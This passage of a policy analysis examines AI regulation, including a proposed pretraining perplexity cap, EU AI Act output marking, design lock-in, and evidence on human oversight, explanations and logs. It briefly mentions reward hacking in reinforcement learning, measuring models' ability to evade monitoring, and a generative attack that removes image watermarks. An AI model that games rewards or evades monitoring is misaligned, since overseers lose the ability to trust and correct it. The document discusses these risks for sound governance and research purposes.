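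Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models both have a total loss of 100 on a passage, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63. Testers can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead. The two companies also currently use different test material, each drawn from its own code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test.

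### Would a limit favour reinforcement learning?

The third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if a limit applied only to pretraining. Kaplan expects this, and he considers reinforcement learning possibly more dangerous. A model rewarded for results may learn to get the reward in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

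Whether he is right depends on how the two stages interact. If they are substitutes, a company that cannot improve one will spend more on the other. If reinforcement learning works much better on a stronger pretrained model, a cap would hold back both stages and weaken the incentive to switch.

OpenAI's history supports Kaplan's view. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models, so a perplexity limit would hardly have affected it. Since then, OpenAI's pretraining has improved sharply, which suggests that the company still sees large gains there. Larsen and colleagues say it is unclear how much further later training can go without better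 pretraining, but they find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough to build a superhuman AI researcher.

Even if Kaplan is right about the incentive, a limit could still be worth having. Pachocki listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness, and his wording allows for other measurements. His proposal could therefore be combined with Kaplan's, which is to track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

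Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite its gaps, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. Someone could steal those discoveries, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had put it at a real disadvantage to competitors. The pause came before Pachocki published his proposal, so it is not evidence that the measure has changed anyone's training. It would be better evidence if a company changed its test data, its tokens or its mix of training stages as a limit came closer.

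### Marking what models produce

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their text, image, audio and video output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The requirement applied from 2 August 2026 to new systems and from 2 December to those already on the market. The marks must be effective, reliable and robust as far as is technically feasible, which left developers to guess which technique would satisfy an authority.

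The simplest technique is to attach metadata, a signed record of where a file came from. A program can add this record after the model has finished, so the model does not need to change, but a screenshot of the file will not include it. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as small changes to an image that people cannot see.

One common method of marking text uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and makes the system slightly more likely to choose from one of them. In 200 tokens of unmarked text, about 100 would come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of about 7. The chance that a detector would find 140 or more by accident is less than one in 100 million. In 20 tokens, the same proportion or more would occur by accident about 6% of the time, so the method cannot reliably mark a short reply. The method also has to run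 while the model writes. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot make users keep that step, and would have to train the pattern into the model itself.

Large companies built such systems long before the EU's code of practice on marking was final.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Google, OpenAI and five other companies promise the White House to develop ways of marking AI-generated content |
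| August 2023 | Google introduces SynthID, an invisible watermark for images, which it later extends to audio, text and video |
| February 2024 | OpenAI adds signed metadata to images from DALL·E 3, using an open standard called C2PA |
| August 2024 | OpenAI confirms that it has a text watermark it has not released |
| November 2025 | Google adds C2PA metadata to images from a new model that also uses SynthID |
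| December 2025 | The Commission publishes the first draft of the code |

The first draft called for several layers of marking because no single technique was good enough. The second, in March 2026, narrowed these to secured metadata combined with a watermark, and made other methods, such as logging outputs, optional. Google and OpenAI had each started with one of these two layers for images, and neither had to discard it because an image can carry both. OpenAI was further from what the drafts called for with text. It had held back its text watermark partly because people could defeat it by translating the text, and partly because the company feared stigmatising people who use AI to write in a second language.

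The early work fits the pattern of cheap preparation that is useful under many rules, but the AI Act was only one reason for it. The White House pledge came first, China has required hidden labels since September 2025, and California has its own marking law. Companies also had other reasons to want to recognise their own output, such as keeping it out of future training data.

### Withholding a model and checking ages

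A company can also withhold a model from a market while it waits for the rules there to become clear. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that the problem was data protection law, not the AI Act. The terms for Llama 3.2, released that September, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models, although Europeans could still use products that others built with them.

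The structure of the models determined how much Meta withheld. Meta built Llama 3.2's image models by attaching a separate image-processing part to an existing language model, so it could still offer Europeans the text-only versions. It trained Llama 4, released in April 2025, on text and images together, so the same restriction covered the whole family. There is no sign that Meta chose either structure for legal reasons. Still, a developer who expects different rules in different regions has a reason to keep a disputed ability in a separate module.

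Age checks can be easier to add to a finished product. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 within a month and introduce a system to estimate users' ages. The day before, two US senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. The bill cannot have been the company's only reason, because it was also facing lawsuits from families and questions from regulators, and one day was far too short to design the change. The age check controls who can chat without changing the underlying model, so the company could adjust it if legislators chose a different age or method of proof.

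## When does a design made for an early rule become hard to change?

An age check is easy to replace if the law changes, but other designs outlast the rule that prompted them because replacing them costs too much. Economic theory and examples from older industries show how this happens. Direct evidence from AI products is scarce because few AI rules have existed long enough to change after companies designed products to comply with them.

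### How to recognise lock-in

An early design is locked in if all of the following are true:

- The rule, or the accepted reading of it, has changed since developers chose the design.
- A team starting from scratch today would choose a different design.
- The old design stays because switching would cost more than it would bring in.

Suppose the maker of the loan software in the earlier worked example built an approval queue, and the final rule accepts either a queue or a simple stop control. The queue costs 0.5 units a year more to run than the stop control, and replacing it costs 3.5 units. If the product has five years left on the market, switching saves running costs worth 1.9 units today at a 10% discount rate. That is less than the cost of replacement, so the company keeps the queue, and the design is locked in. If the product would sell indefinitely, switching would save 5 units, and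 the company should replace the queue.

The bank that buys the software may keep the queue because it catches mistakes, so the queue's survival alone doesn't show that it is locked in. Even the textbook example of lock-in is disputed. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with the QWERTY keyboard although a better layout existed. Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was only weak evidence that the rival layout was better.

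Some designs made for an early rule are easy to change. For example, a developer who added extra options to a medical recommendation can hide them with a small change to the screen.

### Interfaces that many companies share

A design is harder to replace when its value to each user depends on how many others use it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled a market in which two technologies compete and users arrive in random order.

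Suppose half the companies in an industry value data format A at 10 and format B at 8, and the other half value them the other way round. Each company that adopts a format raises its value to later adopters by 0.1. At first, every company picks the format it prefers. But if B gets more than 20 companies ahead, even companies that prefer A choose B, because the benefit of its larger network outweighs their preference. Every later company then also chooses B, so its lead keeps growing. Chance in the order of early adopters can therefore decide which format wins, and Arthur showed that the winner may be the technology that would have served users worse in the long run.

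A design made for an early rule becomes hard to change only if companies need a common format, translating between formats is expensive or loses information, and nobody can make everyone switch together. Online advertising's consent string meets most of these conditions, and its core survived years of litigation while the banners around it changed. But Google was able to push publishers towards a revised string, so one powerful participant can make such a design easier to change. The string's survival also only suggests that it was hard to replace, because it is unclear what format the industry would choose today.

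### Approval for one version at a time

Many medical device makers lock their models because of the cost of renewed approval, and that cost can also preserve an outdated design. Zanon Diaz and colleagues describe a similar effect in software that inspects the riskiest medical devices in the factory. Manufacturers must validate this software before use and again after any change, so the researchers consider only models that stay fixed once installed. They consider retraining models while in use to be outside current best practice.

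The validation test can discourage improvement. In the 299-item test described earlier, which allows no missed defects, a new model that catches 99.5% of defects has only a 22% chance of passing on fresh items (0.995^299), although it is better than the 99% the test is meant to demonstrate. A model that catches 99.9% has a 74% chance. Tests that allow a few misses need considerably larger samples. A manufacturer with an approved model therefore has to pay for a test it might fail each time it tries to introduce a better model.

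The need for re-approval locks in a design only if a change is large enough to require re-approval and the improvement is worth less than re-approval costs. A predetermined change control plan lowers that cost for changes the maker foresaw. Zanon Diaz and colleagues analyse the rules but do not count manufacturers that kept an inferior model, so their work supports the idea that re-approval can lock in a design but does not show how often it does.

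### Exemptions for systems already on sale

Legislators often exempt existing products from a new rule. This is fair to companies that followed the old rule, but it gives them a reason to keep those products.

The AI Act's grace period for older high-risk systems, in Article 111(2), is such an exemption. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the cut-off now differs by type of system. To qualify, a stand-alone system must be on the market before 2 December 2027, and a system in a regulated product before 2 August 2028.

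The exemption has no end date, except for systems intended for public authorities. A provider that sells its first CV-ranking system in November 2027 can keep selling copies of that design as long as private customers want it.

Suppose a redesign would earn the provider 2 units and full compliance would cost 3. Without the exemption, the provider would have to pay the 3 units whether or not it redesigned the system, so it would carry out the redesign to earn the 2. With the exemption, it would pay the 3 units only if it redesigned, so the law creates a switching cost that would leave the provider 1 unit worse off for making the change.

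How strongly this discourages updates depends on what counts as a significant change. In the recitals to the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council say that the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged" and that a "significant change" ends it. A provider that retrains the same model on newer applications may not know which phrase applies. The Act's related concept of substantial modification offers limited help, because it depends on whether the provider planned the change in its first conformity assessment, and an exempt system may never have had one.

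Evidence from the car industry suggests that such exemptions prolong the life of old designs. In *Differentiated Regulation* (1982), the economist Howard Gruenspecht calculated that stricter emission limits for new cars could increase total pollution for some years, because higher prices would lead people to keep older, dirtier cars. Exempt software could last longer than old cars because it does not wear out, and Article 111(2) even allows the sale of new copies. But an exempt product can be hard to sell if customers ask for compliance in their contracts.

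### Standards that copy early practice

Since 1985, EU product laws have often set only basic requirements and left the technical detail to standards bodies. *The EU AI Act* (Kutscher, 2025) points out that AI developers had already set up their own business practices, codes of conduct and ethical frameworks before the Act arrived. Companies' expertise and money can also give them influence over how rules develop. If they help write a standard, they may make their existing technique the officially recognised one.

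A standard makes a design hard to change if it prescribes a technique instead of a result and following it brings a legal advantage, such as the presumption of conformity. Developers may use other methods, but they then lose that advantage.

The clearest example so far from the AI Act is a counterexample. In 2025, Zanon Diaz and colleagues expected ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, to be among the standards harmonised with the Act. The Commission instead obtained a separate European standard, EN 18286.

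Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, attribute the mismatch between the international standards and the AI Act to different meanings of risk. The standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to the health, safety and rights of people outside the organisation. Early practice does not automatically become law, even when it is already an international standard. A company that had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 early could probably reuse many of its records, but it had not obtained the legal benefit it might have expected.

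### When procedures become the meaning of the law

Courts and regulators can also turn early practice into law without a technical standard. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates help to determine what it requires. When a law imposes a vague duty, companies respond by writing policies, appointing officers and setting up complaint procedures, which lawyers and consultants spread as good practice. Judges then start to treat the presence of these measures as evidence that a company obeyed the law.

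Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested this theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) with a sample of 1,024 US federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to companies' procedures, often without examining whether they worked. In 1998, the US Supreme Court allowed employers to avoid liability in some harassment cases by showing both that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help available.

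The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied the theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He argued that companies and their suppliers were responding to vague privacy laws with paper trails, assessments and compliance software, which then took the place of real protection. His account is more persuasive about what companies do than about how far courts will accept those measures. Belgium's Market Court, for example, did not accept IAB Europe's one-off tests of consent software as an adequate safeguard.

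A design made for an early rule can become hard to change when the duty is vague, the outcome is harder to observe than the procedure, and officials accept the procedure without testing it. The AI Act's human oversight requirement could meet all three conditions. A system can easily record that a recruiter clicked "approve", but an authority can't easily tell whether the recruiter thought about the decision. If authorities came to accept the click as proof of oversight, a developer with a better method would still have a reason to keep the button.

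### Catalytic converters

A design chosen under pressure from an unsettled rule can last for decades, as American car emission controls show. In 1970, Congress required carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90% within roughly five years, although they did not yet have a proven way to do so. The deadlines then changed repeatedly.

| Year | Change to the limits |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Congress sets limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide for 1975 models, and on nitrogen oxides for 1976 models |
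| 1973 | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) delays both by a year and sets weaker interim limits |
| 1974 | Congress delays the limits to 1977 and 1978 |
| 1975 | The EPA delays the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to 1978 |
| 1977 | Congress delays the limits again, to 1980 and 1981, and relaxes the one for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile |

Most manufacturers chose the catalytic converter, an exhaust device that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. They fitted it to most 1975 models even though the original limits no longer applied that year. Lead ruins the catalyst, so from 1974 the EPA required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol.

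Honda changed the engine instead. Its CVCC design ignited a fuel-rich mixture in a small chamber, and the flame then burned a much thinner mixture in the main cylinder. The 1975 Civic CVCC met the original 1975 limits without a converter and could run on leaded or unleaded petrol. Honda could do this because the law limited grams of pollution per mile and did not prescribe a device.

It is unclear whether the converter was locked in. The rule certainly changed after manufacturers had chosen it, and unleaded petrol and large-scale production made it more attractive to each additional company, much as in Arthur's model. It is less likely that carmakers starting again would have chosen something else. Around 1980, manufacturers moved to the three-way catalyst, which also removes nitrogen oxides, and Honda itself abandoned the CVCC engine for fuel injection and catalysts during the 1980s. Honda's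 switch is the best evidence that the converter survived on merit, but it is not conclusive because the market was by then already built around converters.

The three-way catalyst discouraged engines that save fuel by running with extra air, because it works well only when the engine receives almost exactly the amount of air needed to burn its fuel. But the catalytic converter also hastened the removal of lead from petrol, and the EPA says new cars now emit 98% to 99% less of most exhaust pollutants than cars of the 1960s. If this was lock-in, it was probably not harmful overall.

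The case is only limited reassurance about AI. Inspectors can measure exhaust gases in grams, so a company with an unusual engine could prove that it worked. Several of the AI Act's requirements, such as logging and human oversight, call for features rather than a measured result, so a developer with an unusual alternative may have no equivalent test to pass.

### Do the AI Act's standards assume a fixed product?

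An AI agent plans a task and carries it out in several steps, using tools such as email or databases, with little human involvement. Nannini and colleagues argue that the AI Act's first standards suit agents badly and will set precedents that will be "difficult to reverse" in later revisions.

The argument starts with the EU's usual approach to product safety, in which an assessor checks a product against a list of requirements and authorities then monitor the product as sold. This works if the properties that matter are known at the time of sale. Suppose a recruitment agent ranks candidates, arranges interviews, drafts rejection emails and remembers how recruiters responded to its earlier suggestions. After a thousand responses, it may rank the same person differently although nobody has changed its code or retrained its model.

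The Act allows for changes that a provider defined in advance, and EN 18286 provides a way to treat the effects of learning as planned maintenance. But the provider of the recruitment agent can set limits on the drift without being able to predict its course, and the Commission has not said whether such drift counts as "foreseen". Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift cannot be traced does not meet the Act's requirements. They consider the minimum to be versioned records of the agent's state, continuous monitoring and automatic drift detection.

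The Act's human oversight requirement raises a similar difficulty. It fits a system that shows one result to one reviewer, but if an agent delegates work to other agents, people may never see the intermediate results. Researchers have not yet established how to measure whether oversight of such a chain is effective.

The argument is convincing about conformity assessment, which does examine a system at one point in time, but less convincing as a criticism of the standards as a whole. The same paper reports that the draft risk management standard requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness, and that the drafts on oversight and cybersecurity are meant to cover agents. Most of these drafts were confidential when the paper appeared in April 2026, so its description is based on their official scope and what the Act logically requires.

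The July 2026 amendment introduced a new list of categories for designating notified bodies, including one for emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI", and another for systems that learn from their environment. This should help authorities check whether an assessor is competent to examine an agent, but it does not change what the assessor has to examine.

Nobody can yet test the prediction that the standards will be hard to reverse. According to Portail Qualité, the committee drafting them had published 18 standards and was still developing 35. Only the quality management standard has legal effect so far. CEN-CENELEC plans to start revising any fast-tracked standard as soon as it is published.

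There are still two reasons to believe the prediction. Once companies hold certificates and assessors have trained staff for the first version, both have reason to resist a different approach. Evidence of problems may also arrive late. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision, could reveal where a standard fails, but Nannini and colleagues found no formal way for sandbox results to reach the committee. The amendment requires national sandboxes to be operational by 2 August 2027, only four months before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin.

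If the recent pace continues, standards bodies could also take longer to correct the standards than legislators would take to correct the statute. The EU took about eight months to propose and enact the 2026 amendment, whereas the first standard took almost three and a half years from request to citation.

For now, a developer of agents can reduce the risk by regularly saving the agent's memory in a form that can be restored later. An assessor could treat each saved state as a fixed version, and a later standard based on continuous monitoring would probably need the same records. Permanently disabling the agent's memory to satisfy the first standards would be riskier.

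### What cheap code changes

The main objection to this argument is that software is easier to change than a car factory. A developer can replace a program without new machinery, and AI now writes much of the code, so a redesign that once took a team several months may take far less time. On this view, companies will rebuild their systems whenever the law changes.

The objection is right about the cost of writing code, but code is only part of the cost of switching. Suppose a redesign costs 100 units, with 40 for code, 35 for testing and approval, 15 for new data and 10 for coordinating with customers. If AI cuts the cost of code by 80%, the total falls to 68. If code were free, the total would still be 60. The GDPR features that severely slowed Redis took only about 120 lines of code and configuration, so code was not the main expense there.

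| Source of lock-in | What cheaper code makes easier | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shared interface | Translating between formats, or supporting two at once | Agreeing on a switch, and recovering information the old format never recorded |
| Re-approval | Preparing a new version and its documents | Fresh test cases and the reviewer's time |
| Exemption for older systems | The redesign itself | Compliance duties that the redesign triggers |
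| Technical standard | Adapting a product to a revised standard | Agreement among the drafters and the Commission's review |
| Accepted company procedure | Building a better alternative | Persuading courts and regulators to accept it |

Making code easier to write therefore weakens lock-in most inside a single company's product, where no outsider has to agree to the change. It can make the other forms of lock-in more harmful. A medical software company that can produce a better model every week loses more from a slow approval than one that produces a new model every two years. Making documents easier to write could also strengthen the process Edelman described, because a company can generate an impressive set of policies without changing how its system works.

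Falling engineering costs also affect whether it is better to build early or wait. If AI made all engineering work cheaper by the same proportion, the ranking in the earlier worked example would stay the same. But AI may help most with retrofits, which involve a lot of tedious work on existing code. If only the cost of a retrofit changed, from 3 units to 1.5, the expected cost of waiting in the 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 case would fall from 2.10 to 1.05, below the 1.24 for a modular hook. Waiting would then be the cheapest choice, as long as the company had kept the data it would need and no outsider had to approve the change.

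## Do the features fixed by early compliance make systems safer?

A feature that is expensive to remove is not necessarily worth keeping. It may protect people, or it may only cost the company money.

A feature is relevant to safety if it makes a stated harm less likely or less severe in actual use. To apply this test, an evaluator names the harm, traces how the feature would reduce it, and looks for evidence that it does so in practice. On an aircraft, for example, a ground-proximity alarm can prevent a crash. A flight recorder helps investigators explain a crash, and a certificate on the cockpit wall neither prevents nor explains one.

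Developers have built or planned five features with expected rules at least partly in mind: human oversight, explanations, logs, marks on AI output and locked models. Most of the experiments on these features used simulated tasks with planted errors, not products on sale. The experiments tested the features themselves, not whether companies that added them early had fewer accidents than those that added them late.

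### Human oversight

The AI Act's oversight duty is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to *Better together*, a legal article on Article 14. The person overseeing the system is expected to notice its mistakes and correct them.

Suppose software makes the wrong decision on 10 of every 100 loan applications. A reviewer who corrects half of these mistakes but wrongly reverses 5% of the 90 correct decisions removes five mistakes and adds 4.5, so the total falls only from 10 to 9.5. If the software made only two mistakes per 100, the same reviewer would correct one and add 4.9, raising the total from 2 to 5.9.

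Let e be the software's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly reverses. The final error rate is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f, so review reduces mistakes only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f. This counts all mistakes equally, so review could still be worthwhile if the reviewer catches the most harmful ones.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found a similar pattern. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Combining them improved performance by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

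Automation bias is one reason people miss errors. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists rated the mammograms correctly.

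| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Article 14 requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice.

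The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. It was probably larger among physicians who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better alone. The model, GPT-4o, is now old, but the trial measured how people respond to errors, which matters for newer models too.

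The experiment closest to the CV-screening example tested for discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs. Some decided alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

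The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Without AI they had favoured women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the bias over nationality. The professionals often ignored the AI, although most would have earned more by always following it. Oversight failed both when people let a biased AI influence them and when they overrode a fair one to suit their own preferences. The study came from the European Commission's own research centre. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab (2025), concludes that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

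Other evidence is more favourable. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with little reason to check carefully. In a real medical setting, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes, but it did not test whether they would have caught a wrong one.

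### Can oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can increase harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, and found that many treat a risky algorithm as acceptable because a person oversees it. If people cannot oversee the algorithm effectively, a government may adopt a system it should have rejected. When the system fails, the blame falls on the employee who approved its output instead of on the managers who bought it.

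His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. Green cites studies of US courts where judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also describes an experiment he conducted with Chen, in which showing people a risk score did not make their pretrial decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened racial disparities.

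The argument depends on what would have happened without the duty. *Loomis* shows a court using oversight to justify a questionable tool, but it does not show how often governments would otherwise have rejected such tools. If governments would have adopted them anyway with no human check, even weak oversight might help. Green also cites a counterexample, a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He would keep oversight, but he proposes that agencies first publish evidence that it works for a particular system and adopt the system only after public review and approval.

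The details of a design can matter more than how strict it looks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A recruitment system that requires a decision on every applicant could therefore still fail if "approve" takes one click and "override" requires a written explanation. Asking recruiters to record their own view before they see the ranking might work better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that such "cognitive forcing" reduces overreliance but takes more effort.

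These experiments tested the review of individual decisions. They provide little evidence about a stop control, which could limit harm if a monitoring system or a complaint reveals a problem.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

An explanation could reduce harm by helping a reviewer notice a wrong recommendation or helping the person affected challenge a wrong decision.

For years, developers did not know whether the GDPR required them to explain automated decisions. Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation, but recitals only help to interpret a law. Under the binding articles, people are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Scholars disagreed about whether this was a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed, according to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026).

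The EU's top court settled much of the dispute in February 2025, almost seven years after the GDPR began to apply. In Case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested her credit was very good.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the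 information to an authority or court, which decides how much she may see. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

### The tools developers built

By the time of the ruling, developers had been using two main types of explanation tool for years. SHAP, published in 2017, divides a model's result among its inputs. Suppose a typical applicant has a 50% chance of getting a loan. A low income alone would reduce this to 40%, a large debt alone to 35%, and both together to 15%. SHAP averages each factor's effect over every order in which it could be added:

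- **Low income:** a loss of 10 points if added first and 20 if added second, so 15 on average.
- **Large debt:** a loss of 15 points if added first and 25 if added second, so 20 on average.

Together these account for the full 35-point fall. With a counterfactual explanation, the person instead learns what would have changed the outcome, for example "you would have got the loan if your debt had been €2,000 lower".

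The court did not prescribe a technique, but its suggestion resembles a counterfactual more than a list of weights. A developer who had built only SHAP may have been able to add counterfactuals without rebuilding the model, because both tools can examine a finished model from outside. For fraud detection, *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) recommends SHAP for every transaction and counterfactuals only for blocked transactions that a customer disputes or an analyst reviews, an estimated 2% to 5% of those blocked.

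Neither tool guarantees a truthful explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that SHAP can mislead when it tests unrealistic combinations of inputs, and that someone can manipulate its results. A company could then give an explanation that leaves out the real reason for a refusal.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Explanations do not seem to help reviewers much. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis in which AI predictions improved people's decisions but adding explanations did not improve them further. It also cites several other studies in which explanations made people accept more advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

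Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found the same for written explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income exceeded a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy, but they led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so professionals might respond differently.

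The recruiters and bankers in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues also saw explanations, which showed how much each characteristic, including gender, had counted for or against an applicant. The biased AI still influenced them. The experiment did not include an AI without explanations, so the explanations may have reduced this influence a little.

Some explanations do seem to work. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports the improvement its title describes in an experiment on parole decisions. An explanation designed to expose one kind of problem, such as unfair treatment, may be more useful than a general account of the model.

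This evidence also bears on the US exemption for medical software whose reasoning a health professional can review. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, criticises the FDA for citing only one article, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. The recent trials with radiologists and physicians support that concern much better. But the research on explanations suggests that showing professionals the basis for a recommendation may not be enough to protect patients.

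None of these experiments tested whether explanations help the person affected to challenge a decision, which was the benefit that mattered most to the court. The Austrian customer could have used an accurate explanation to point out a mistake even if it would not have helped an employee find one. To support such a challenge, a strict design needs to explain the actual decision, while a loose one might describe only how credit scoring works in general.

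### Logs

Logs can help investigators prevent later accidents, though not the first one. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found from the car's data that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever the system changed its classification, it disregarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Investigators could not have learned this from a log of only the system's final output. The board also found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and that Uber had done too little to prevent such complacency.

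Investigators' findings reduce harm only if someone acts on them in time. Within weeks of a Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, data from the plane's flight recorder pointed to a faulty sensor. Airlines kept flying the model, and a second one crashed the following March.

Logs can also reveal problems too gradual to appear in accident reports. According to *AEGIS*, Babic and colleagues analysed 943 adverse events involving AI medical devices in the FDA's database and concluded that monitoring devices through such reports was insufficient. A slow loss of accuracy does not count as an adverse event, so nobody has to report it. A hospital that logged every prediction and later compared it with the patient's diagnosis could detect the decline.

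How much a log helps therefore depends on what it records. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* interprets Article 12 as covering model versions, inputs, outputs, times, users' actions and overrides. A log this detailed can also be used to check whether human oversight is working. For example, the CV-screening company could use it to find out that recruiters spend two seconds on each rejection, which it could not do with only one entry per batch.

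### Marks on AI output

Marks are meant to stop people from mistaking artificial content for real recordings or human writing. For this to work, the mark has to survive, a website or program has to check for it, and the viewer has to notice the resulting label and take it into account.

Editing can break the first link. In the method of marking text described earlier, a passage of 200 tokens might contain 140 from the favoured half of the vocabulary. Rewriting the whole passage removes the mark, while rewriting half of it leaves about 120 tokens from the favoured half. A detector sensitive enough to catch the half-rewritten passage would also wrongly flag about three in every 1,000 passages written by people, because human writing sometimes reaches 120 by chance.

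Image watermarks can survive cropping or compression better than metadata survives a screenshot, but a determined person may be able to remove them. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added noise to marked images and had a generative model reconstruct them. This removed 93% to 99% of the marks made by one method, while ordinary editing removed no more than 3%. Newer watermarks may resist this attack better.

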